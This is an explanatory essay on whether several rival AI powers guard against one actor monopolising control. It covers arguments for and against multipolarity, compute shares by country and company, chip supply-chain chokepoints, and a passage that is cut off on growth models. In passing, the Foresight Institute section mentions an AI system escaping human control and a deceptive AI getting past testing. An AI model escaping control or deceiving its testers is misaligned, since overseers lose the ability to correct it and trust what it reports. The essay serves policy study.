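# Several AI powers instead of one: does multipolar development prevent a global monopoly on control?

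## What the claim says and who makes it

In multipolar AI development, several states, companies or alliances each build and run the most advanced artificial intelligence and none can dictate to the rest, whereas in unipolar development one of them can. AI governance researchers care about the difference because they expect the technology to give its owners political and military power, possibly a great deal, and they fear that a single owner could end up ruling everyone else. A common answer is that the world is safer with several owners than with one. The barest form of this view allows each owner to be undemocratic and to hold a monopoly on its own territory, as long as there are several owners.

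Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Building either requires compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. A *pole* is a state, company or bloc that can build and run frontier AI, the most capable AI at a given time, without another's permission. A rich country that rents all its AI from a Californian company is not a pole, because the company or the US government can cut off the supply. A *bloc* is a group of states that share one AI supply, usually under a leading state. An *internal monopoly* exists where a single government, company or small group controls the AI inside a pole.

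Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gave the extreme unipolar case its usual name, "singleton", meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The most feared route to a singleton is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

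### How many poles, and who holds power inside them

The word "multipolar" conflates two questions, how many poles exist and how power is divided within each. Counting the poles answers only the first. Bostrom gives both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as examples of a singleton, and he adds that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Likewise, in a world of three or five poles, any pole might be an open society or a tyranny. This gives four combinations, since there can be one pole or several, and power within them can be shared or concentrated.

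| | Many people or institutions share control inside each pole | One government, company or small group controls AI inside each pole |
|---|---|---|
| **One pole** | A democratic world republic, or a single AGI project that many governments oversee | A world dictatorship, or one company that has shut out every rival |
| **Several poles** | Rival open societies, each with many competing developers | **The claim's own case:** a few rival blocs, each an internal monopoly |

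The boxes differ in what restrains the people in charge. Leaders of a shared world project would be restrained only from inside it, by votes, courts and divided control of the machinery, and nothing would restrain a world dictator. Leaders of rival open societies have opponents at home and competitors abroad. In the case the claim is about, any restraint has to come from competitors abroad, because by assumption nobody at home can refuse the monopolist.

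An internal monopoly on advanced AI may also be tighter than past dictatorships. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay he wrote at OpenAI but in his own name, Dean Ball argues that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people, because rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Autonomous systems may soon replace the soldiers and officials, and data centres may replace taxpayers as the source of revenue. A ruler could then govern without that cooperation. Past rivalries between states all took place while rulers still needed it, so they are useful but imperfect evidence about rivalry between AI monopolies.

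### Three claims in one

People who say that several poles keep the world safe may mean any of three things:

1. No one gains total control.
2. People and states keep a choice.
3. The example of one pole helps to correct mistakes in another.

Each of these can fail while the others hold.

No one can gain total control as long as the poles remain close enough in strength, or the weaker ones respond when a leader emerges. Weaker powers can build up their own strength or form alliances to stop the strongest, which scholars of international relations call *balancing*. A decisive strategic advantage would end balancing, and an agreement among the powers might too. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to cover a world in which all the advanced powers come to accept the same values, or a single self-enforcing code, and act on them together. The values need not be good ones. Three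 rulers who agreed to keep one another in office would still look like three separate poles, but they might amount to a singleton if the agreement were tight enough.

Choice depends on *exit*, which means leaving a pole or switching from its AI to another's. The lack of a world ruler does not guarantee exit. No power ruled the world during the Cold War, yet from 1961 the Berlin Wall kept most East Germans from leaving. Among states, the question is most pressing for *middle powers*, which have real resources but cannot match the United States or China alone. Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* describes AI as a duopoly of closed American models and Chinese open-weight ones (anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it). A country that rents closed models accepts the labs' prices and terms. At a summit of the BRICS+ group of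 emerging economies, Xi Jinping proposed that members pool compute and share foundation models, which would be closer to owning them. But China requires models in its jurisdiction to align with state objectives, and according to the article, a project led by Beijing is unlikely to shed that requirement. India and France have proposed a third framework, built on strategic autonomy and democratic values. Whether the American and Chinese offers leave middle powers a choice depends a good deal on how restrictive the conditions attached to each are.

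Bostrom's note gives the best short statement of the idea that outside examples correct mistakes, although he thinks a singleton likely and possibly useful. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system might lose ground to its competitors. Other states might invade or intervene, and some of its people might emigrate. Foreign science and technology might reach it through trade, copying, publication or theft, a process known as *diffusion*. The sight of more flourishing societies might also inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom says that none of these mechanisms would operate in a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately preserve regional diversity to make up for some of the loss.

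Without such mechanisms, the danger is *lock-in*, where nobody can change the values or the rulers any longer. A single global lock-in is impossible as long as several poles exist, but three local ones could still exist side by side if each regime can keep its people in and foreign ideas out.

### The case for many AIs

The Foresight Institute, which funds work on secure AI and neurotechnology, has published one of the more detailed arguments for a multipolar future. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* first criticises the fact that most scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years end with one winner, either a lab that works with or belongs to a government, or an AI system that escapes human control. It also says that many people consider centralisation both safer and more likely.

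The post concedes four dangers in a multipolar world. Many actors could get AI-enhanced bioweapons and cyberweapons. Any owner of an AGI might attempt a takeover, so everyone would have to stay on guard. Societies could get stuck in "multipolar traps", where each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off. The United States might also miss its current chance to take over first and spread Enlightenment values before China catches up or sabotages the effort.

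Against these it sets seven dangers of leaving AGI to one organisation:

- Central control could permanently fix values that much of humanity rejects.
- Large institutions tend to stagnate, as the post thinks the ethics boards that vet research on human subjects have done.
- A contest for ultimate power favours whoever is most ruthless.
- Capability gathered in one place gives attackers one target, and one accident can do far more harm.
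- One organisation tests its systems less thoroughly than a whole ecosystem would, so a deceptive AI has a better chance of getting past it.
- Rivals who expect a takeover may strike first, some of them with nuclear weapons.
- Unipolar rule has a historical association with totalitarianism and genocide.

Some of this carries over to a world of a few monopolistic blocs. Rivals give a stagnant institution a reason to improve, and an accident in one bloc need not disable the AI of all the others. But the ruthless would still compete for the top job in each bloc, and each bloc could still permanently fix its own values within its borders. The fear of a first strike eases only while no bloc seems about to pull ahead. The appeal to history is the weakest support for a world of blocs. No government has ever ruled the whole world, so the totalitarian record comes from states that had powerful rivals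 at the time. That record is a good argument for dividing power inside a state, but under the claim, power inside each bloc would not be divided.

A reader commenting under the post adds an argument that would need only two poles. More frontier systems mean better odds that at least one is well aligned, meaning it pursues what people actually want, but also that at least one is badly aligned. Above some level of capability, people could no longer defeat any such system on their own, but if two of them came into conflict, human help might still decide which one won. The commenter sets aside the effects of racing, which is a significant omission.

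The post concludes only that multipolar scenarios might turn out to be the lesser evil and deserve more study than they get. It leaves open how likely they are, and raises questions such as whether control of large data centres guarantees a single winner or whether more efficient models will spread capability. It describes a spectrum from one global authority with one superintelligent system to people, AI agents and institutions cooperating through shared protocols and norms. A handful of governments with nationalised AI projects fall in between. The proposals it favours are much closer to the decentralised end, such as an economy of specialised AI services that together do what one general system would do, or personal AI agents that find and negotiate deals for their owners without a central broker.

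Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction writer, is less tentative. In a short essay from July 2026, he contrasts two visions of a safe future. In "Singleton", the most trustworthy people get there first and build one ultra-powerful superintelligence, and everyone's safety depends on how well they design it. (This is much narrower than Bostrom's singleton, which need not be a machine.) In "Plural", almost everyone has access to many models, and safety comes from decentralised systems and from checks and balances. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world. He accepts them because he thinks more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous to spread.

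That last step is open to doubt. A catastrophe caused by machines more capable than people could not have left a historical record yet, so the lack of one tells us little. A reader of the essay objected that diversity isn't automatically good, since a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not be safe.

In the interview *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) answers the comparison with weapons by classing AI with information technologies such as the printing press and the internet. He reads out a papal bull of 1501 in which Alexander VI insisted on full control of the presses. He says broad access lets defenders secure their own systems, although he expects software intrusions to get worse before they get better. He also doubts that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, because language models lack the network effects that tied customers to operating systems, and switching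 between models can stay nearly free. Emigration and outside information both helped his own family escape a government's control. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at three, and his father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only when he could read uncensored books in America.

Naam comes closest to the claim when he ranks the alternatives. He says competition between several labs with closed models is "way less risk" than one laboratory, and that open weights add further protection. Yet the closed labs he has in mind compete for customers who can switch. If each lab or government had a captive territory, most of what he values in competition would disappear. He and the Foresight Institute both want AI spread much more widely than a few monopolistic blocs would spread it, so several blocs are at best a weaker fallback from their position.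 Naam also says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This condition makes sense because, if any one model could end the world, every additional model would be another chance for that to happen.

People in the AI industry also make versions of this argument. According to Clubic's *« Il ne veut pas me laisser trop de pouvoir »*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, one of the competitors, said on a podcast that competition is much better for the world than one entity growing powerful relative to the others. He also suggested that rival founders start their own labs because they trust only themselves to build the technology. If he is right, there are several labs today as much because founders distrust each other as because anyone planned it.

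In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter calling for wider adoption of open-weight models, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* replies that AI can spread throughout society while ownership of the most powerful systems stays concentrated. Downloadable models weaken a monopolist's control because copies are hard to recall, but they do not end an internal monopoly if one firm or ministry still decides which models to train and which to release.

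### The case for one

Bostrom takes singletons seriously because every kind of singleton could solve global coordination problems, some of which may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top. His examples include arms races, a race to colonise space that burns up its resources, and evolutionary pressures with terrible results. Another is extreme inequality, as when one state or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. He suggests that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. So part of the case for one authority comes from the same fear as the case for many, that one power will dominate the rest. Bostrom acknowledges that a whole civilisation goes bad if its singleton does.

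Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, sets out a recent version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively prefers a single project with at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, governed by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. The monopoly would let the developer slow down or pause while AI was improving fastest, and he thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable. It would also make it easier to ban the most dangerous uses and to guard the trained model against theft. He wants a coalition because each member would fear domination by the others and so insist on checks. He has serious reservations because the arrangement would be very unusual, bureaucracy might lead to bad decisions, and power might become more concentrated than it would under well-regulated private companies.

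Forethought's companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), gives a rough measure of why the internal division of power matters so much. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more, and replacing one dictator with three gains less than half of one. The measure concerns the diversity of moral views in charge and ignores any restraint that rivals exert on one another, so a defender of several blocs can fairly reject it, provided that restraint is real.

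Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also leans towards a coalition. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a hostile commentary, quotes him telling CBS that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could, and that some joint governance by elected governments might be the way to go. Altman reportedly described three possible endgames for AI to OpenAI's staff. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* and Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* both relay the account, which The Information published on 19 October 2026 from unnamed sources. In one, the main labs merge into a consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In another, which Altman called terrible, a single company would "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs.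 He seemed to prefer the third, an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, which would leave several developers in place under common rules.

Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts about the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Believers in dominance expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overwhelm all others, so several poles would last only until one of them built it. Believers in extinction expect people to lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, and Naam comes close to conceding their point with the stated condition. A looser third group expects AI to replace human labour on a large scale without giving anyone a lead big enough to win a war. Several poles could survive for a long time in this third scenario, but a global monopoly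 on control is also least likely there anyway. This group does worry about extreme concentrations of wealth and power, which can form inside any pole.

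## How many independent AI powers there are today

Every version of the argument for multipolar development assumes that several independent AI powers exist, or soon will. The simplest way to check is to see who has the compute. Developers need a lot of it to train a frontier model and more to serve it to users. Because the chips are expensive and most of them cross borders, researchers can roughly count them. They usually count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

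### Shares by country

The newest national figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that counts AI chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18% elsewhere. These shares are by location, so an American company's data centre in Finland counts as Finnish.

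The American share of new compute is growing. It was 60 to 63% between 2022 and 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures as relayed by Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is much lower because many of those chips were weak.

A list with three entries looks like three poles even when one is far bigger than the other two together. The *effective number* of poles corrects for this. Write each pole's share as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

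N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If three poles have a third each, the squared shares are a ninth each and add up to a third, so N, which is 1 divided by that sum, is 3. If one pole has everything, N is 1. With shares of 75%, 15% and 10%, the squares are 0.5625, 0.0225 and 0.01. They add up to 0.595, so N is about 1.7. Almost all of the 0.595 comes from the largest share, because squaring shrinks small fractions much more than large ones. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, where a tiny party shouldn't count for as much as a governing one.

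The example is close to reality. Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. The formula works equally well for spending and models. In *United States vs China*, Heffernan (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud and internet companies would spend roughly $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

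| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Compute supplied, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Compute supplied, first half of 2026 | 78% | 22% with everyone else | | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Notable models, 2024 | 69% | 26% | 5% (Europe only) | 1.8 |
| Capital spending of the largest firms, 2026 | 88% | 12% | left out | 1.3 |

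The table treats all other countries as one pole, which is inaccurate but makes little difference. Splitting their 18% into a hundred tiny shares would raise the result only from 1.8 to 1.9. The range for the first half of 2026 covers every possible division of the remaining 22%. Between 2022 and 2024, when the American share was 60 to 63%, the same calculation would have given at least 1.9, so measured by new hardware, the world has been moving away from multipolarity.

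China's figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its numbers for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China is secretive about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses two methods to estimate the total. One adds up every chip that China could have bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad, and the other works back from what Chinese models need for training and use. Both give roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the article claims confidence only in the order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a higher estimate of 4.6 million, according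 to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Even if uncounted chips doubled China's compute since 2022, the effective number would rise only from 1.8 to about 2.

Likewise, at most two countries can train a frontier model. Dror Poleg's charts of Epoch's database of notable models show that the United States and China now account for nearly all estimated training compute at the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times the computing power.

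### Counting companies instead

The answer changes a lot if we count companies as the AI powers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or any compute they rent abroad.

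If Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle split their 46% equally, Chinese companies count as one owner, and the remaining 24% belongs to many small owners, the squared shares add up to about 0.118, which gives an effective number of 8.5. The four companies differ in size, so the number is a little lower, perhaps eight effective owners of compute, compared with fewer than two effective countries.

However, chip owners and AI developers are not the same companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. It includes Oracle, although Oracle uses its chips mainly to serve cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks that the top labs, which now use only part of the world's AI compute, could use a much larger share within a few years.

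Most of these companies answer to one government, which is a bigger problem. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* attributes this to a private letter from the US Commerce Department that restricted access from other countries and by foreign nationals inside the United States. The trigger was apparently a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, who had heard of ways around the model's safeguards. Amazon is also one of the two main companies that rent computing power to Anthropic. On this evidence, Anthropic can't run a frontier model without government permission, even though it can build one, so it doesn't meet the definition of a pole.

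Companies still have some power of their own. Segal notes that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He adds that the leading labs understand their systems better than their regulators do. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the US military was still using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal thinks it is still unsettled whether firms or the state will govern AI in the United States, but says the Communist Party is clearly in command in China.

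This matters for the claim that internal monopolies are tolerable as long as there are several of them. If the US government merged all American compute into one national project and the Chinese government did the same with China's, the effective number of owners would fall from eight to below two. Most of the plurality in AI today comes from competition among American companies, which an internal monopoly in the United States would end.

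### Who can cut off whom

The effective number measures only size. A country with 10% of the compute should count for more than its share suggests if that is enough to train any model it likes, and for less if it depends on its rival for chips, because the rival could cut off the supply.

Finding out who depends on whom requires following a chip from the factory to the user, not just looking up where companies have their headquarters. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides this chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. It records nine positions for Swiss companies but only one for production in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through its factories. Neither a company's nationality nor a factory's location proves that a government could stop the supply.

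A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investor's commentary by Heffernan that collects figures from other researchers, reports that ASML ships none of these machines to China, although some of its older deep ultraviolet machines still go there. A Shanghai company announced a Chinese-made machine for much coarser chips in 2023, but no chipmaker has put it into use. The Netherlands and Japan remain China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking equipment, according to Chinese customs data for 2025 reported in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. American companies also remain a vital source, partly through Southeast Asia. China's direct imports from the United States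 fell by more than a third that year to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore and Malaysia reached records of $5.7 billion and $3.4 billion. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments can therefore slow Chinese chipmaking by restricting this equipment. China has leverage too, through the rare earth minerals used in the machines. With a trade truce between China and the United States due to expire in January 2027, Miller, in *The chip war's next battleground*, expects supply chains to become the main area of conflict.

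Chip fabrication is a weak point for both the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwanese plants also do nearly all the packaging, which combines the processor and its memory into one unit, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. A war over Taiwan would stop most of the world's supply, including America's. China has its own foundry, SMIC, but its yields are low. Heffernan cites figures from the Center for a New American Security showing that an estimated 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Epoch AI traced chips through trade between industries and concluded that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as the United States.

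AI processors need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can use it. South Korean companies dominate this market. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a generation its Korean rivals first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Mostly for this reason, it expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, the figure could be about 1% by 2028.

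American companies design the large majority of AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Washington can therefore decide through export licences who gets these chips. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress expected about 65% of China's compute in 2027 to run on US-designed chips. Beijing is trying to reduce this dependence. To push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, it has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, even though Washington allows China to buy it.

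The last link is the cloud, where developers rent chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is part of a separate effort to find out who uses the chips rather than who owns them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Chinese developers also rent, and remote access to data centres abroad made up nearly a quarter of China's supply in late 2026. Smuggled chips made up another fifth. In November 2026 the US government imposed sweeping restrictions on Chinese use of overseas data centres. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive said its compute shortage might get worse over the next two years. Smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more vulnerable because they make no profit and need new models to raise money.

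These cut-offs take effect at very different speeds. A government can end access to a rented chip or a hosted model in a day, as it did with Fable. A ban on lithography machines may take years to have much effect, and smuggled chips, stockpiles and downloaded models keep working regardless of US policy. So the United States can slow the growth of Chinese AI, but it can't disable what China already has.

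It is hard to establish how much China could do alone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* investigates whether that is technically plausible. Electricity is less of a constraint, since China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. China is probably a real pole by the definition used here, but one whose size other governments can partly control.

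The United States is closer to being an independent AI power, but it too depends heavily on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. All three suppliers are friendly and need American technology, customers or protection, so they are unlikely to cut it off deliberately, though supplies could still be interrupted by accident.

### The dispute over middle powers

Chatham House, a think tank in London, agrees that the United States and China are firmly ahead but expects the industry to become more multipolar and fragmented if current trends continue. Much of its argument concerns defence budgets, which have reached levels not seen since the early Cold War. The European Union, Israel, South Korea, the UK and Ukraine are all developing companies that make AI for both civilian and military use. Silicon Valley grew out of defence contracts, so the same might happen elsewhere.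 American AI companies are also working more closely with the Pentagon, which gives foreign governments a reason to distrust them and pay for domestic alternatives, even if these cost more or work less well.

Chatham House also makes a financial argument. The large American companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and investors are starting to doubt that the companies will recover the money. If the market fell, attention might move from frontier models to cheaper open-source ones that are good enough for most purposes. Smaller countries have a better chance of succeeding at spreading AI through their economies and finding uses for it than at building the most advanced systems. Chatham House calls its projections speculative.

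Segal is more sceptical. He describes the AI world as bipolar and wonders whether technological sovereignty is "more than a pipe dream" for middle powers. These countries hope to lead in some part of the supply chain, or to gain as much from using AI as others gain from inventing it. But he thinks the followers will never catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of power, chips and capital, and if AI can speed up the development of better AI.

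Only the United States and China are independent AI powers under the strictest definition. *The Two Empires of AI*, by the British politician Tom Tugendhat and the technology entrepreneur Christopher Ahlberg, defines sovereignty as the ability to design, train, run, secure and deploy highly advanced AI for defence and other sensitive work without needing outsiders' permission or depending on them. This takes a small number of exceptional engineers, a great deal of reliable electricity, and investors who can wait years for a return. The Gulf states lack the engineers, though they have the money and energy. Britain has the engineers, but its best-known lab, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Continental Europe should have all three but loses many of its best people to American-owned firms.

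Part of this dispute is about what multipolarity means. Chatham House means a market with more suppliers, while Tugendhat and Ahlberg mean the power to act alone. A country could have a thriving defence software industry that runs on American chips in American-owned data centres. That would support Chatham House's forecast, but the country would not be a pole by Tugendhat and Ahlberg's definition. However, Tugendhat and Ahlberg apply their definition unevenly. They leave chips off their list of requirements, and if they included them, neither empire would be fully independent.

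The trend in compute so far favours the sceptics. Governments have talked about sovereignty for years, and over the same period the American share of new compute has risen from about 60% to 78%. A collapse in frontier spending could still reverse this. That possibility is part of Chatham House's argument, and it cannot be ruled out from chip counts up to mid-2026.

### What middle powers have built, and what they have announced

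Several middle powers have trained language models of their own, including Mistral's in France, the Falcon series in Abu Dhabi, LG's Exaone in South Korea, Sarvam's in India and Preferred Networks' in Japan. None of these countries has the hardware to keep up with the frontier. Germany, Japan and France once led in supercomputing, but by May 2025 Epoch AI considered their role in AI clusters marginal. Stanford HAI counted 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The rest of the world's 18% share of AI compute overstates its independence, because American cloud companies often build data centres abroad and keep control of them.

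Some middle powers are much stronger as suppliers than as AI developers. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has its memory chip makers, and Japan sells chipmaking machines that China still needs. Each can obstruct an AI power by withholding supplies, but that does not give it a frontier model of its own. The Gulf states and India control no comparable chokepoint. The Gulf states contribute capital and energy, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment in AI.

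Counting announced computing clusters as if they were already working makes it look as though there are more AI powers than there are. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, credits the United States alone with 39.7 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the ranking almost certainly adds planned clusters to working ones.

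Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists very large planned projects outside Europe and the United States that total almost 24 gigawatts, compared with the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. It says these projects face a higher risk of falling through than those in Europe or the United States. Smaller projects of several hundred megawatts each are planned in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan.

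Even if most of this goes ahead, the effective number of AI powers will barely rise. The forecast assumes that by 2031 the United States will have about 69% of the world's compute, China around 15%, Europe 5% and other countries 11%, which gives an effective number of 1.9 or 2. Some of the new capacity might also not be independent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies build up AI infrastructure together. If Europe, Japan and South Korea joined the United States in such a bloc, their data centres would enlarge the biggest pole.

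## Whether one pole could outgrow the rest

A world with one large AI power and one smaller one still has two poles, and the smaller can keep restraining the larger as long as their relative sizes stay roughly the same. But if being the largest also makes a pole grow fastest, the others will shrink relative to it, and having several poles will protect people only for a while.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative, and he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

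### How growth can widen a lead

Economic output has grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change, so an economy eight times as large as Britain's today would still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern. A country today can't quickly turn its output into more workers. Once AI and robots do both the mental and the physical work, it can spend its output on more of them, which raises output further and lets it buy still more. The growth rate then rises as the economy gets bigger, which economists call superexponential growth. The argument depends on AGI greatly speeding up growth, which Davidson acknowledges most economists don't expect.

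He represents this kind of growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. The equation implies a growth rate of k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that k is 0.1 and that two poles start with 0.6 and 0.4 of world output, with no trade or copying between them. At first they grow by 6% and 4% per unit of time.

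| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 15 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 16 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

The follower's output grows throughout and nearly triples by the end, so it becomes insignificant only relative to the leader. Shortly before time 17 the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so real growth would have to slow down before then. The equation is therefore useful for showing which way the shares move, but not for predicting when. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years before one country could make up the vast majority of the world economy. He thinks this is plausible because, at the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure might double within weeks.

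The follower falls further behind in size but not in time. It reaches 0.6, the leader's starting point, at about time 8.3, and from then on it repeats the leader's growth with a delay of 8.3 units. It ends up with 7% of world output because the leader grows so much more in the last 8.3 units than in the first.

### Trade and the one-half threshold

The example assumes that each pole grows only from its own resources. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so the economic unit that matters is the trading bloc.

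A pole with 40% of world output would outgrow two others with 30% each if all three kept to themselves. With the same value of k, it would have 82% of world output by time 24. But if the two smaller poles traded freely with each other, they would grow like a single economy that starts at 60%. The numbers in the table would then apply with the roles reversed, and the 40% pole would fall to 7% by time 16. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output, not just the largest share, to ensure that everyone else combined can't outgrow it.

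The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it would now lose to a bloc of everyone else. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share above half. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (American output is a third of everyone else's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives a share of about 73%.) China might pass half if it took the lead, particularly if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. A high share of compute would not be enough, because the threshold is half of all output, including that of farms, mines and factories.

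The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Chipmaking alone takes many essential steps in different countries, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything ASML knows about lithography. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still produce more than half of what remained, and at the growth rates he has in mind it might recover within weeks or months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that kept it on course to outgrow the rest.

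This reply assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of it, while the others, who still trade among themselves, lose only a third of theirs. The leader then has about 43%, which is below the 50% threshold. America's chip suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore decide who passed half of world output by choosing a side. Davidson later made a similar point about ASML, which could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead.

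### Copying, and the effort needed to stop it

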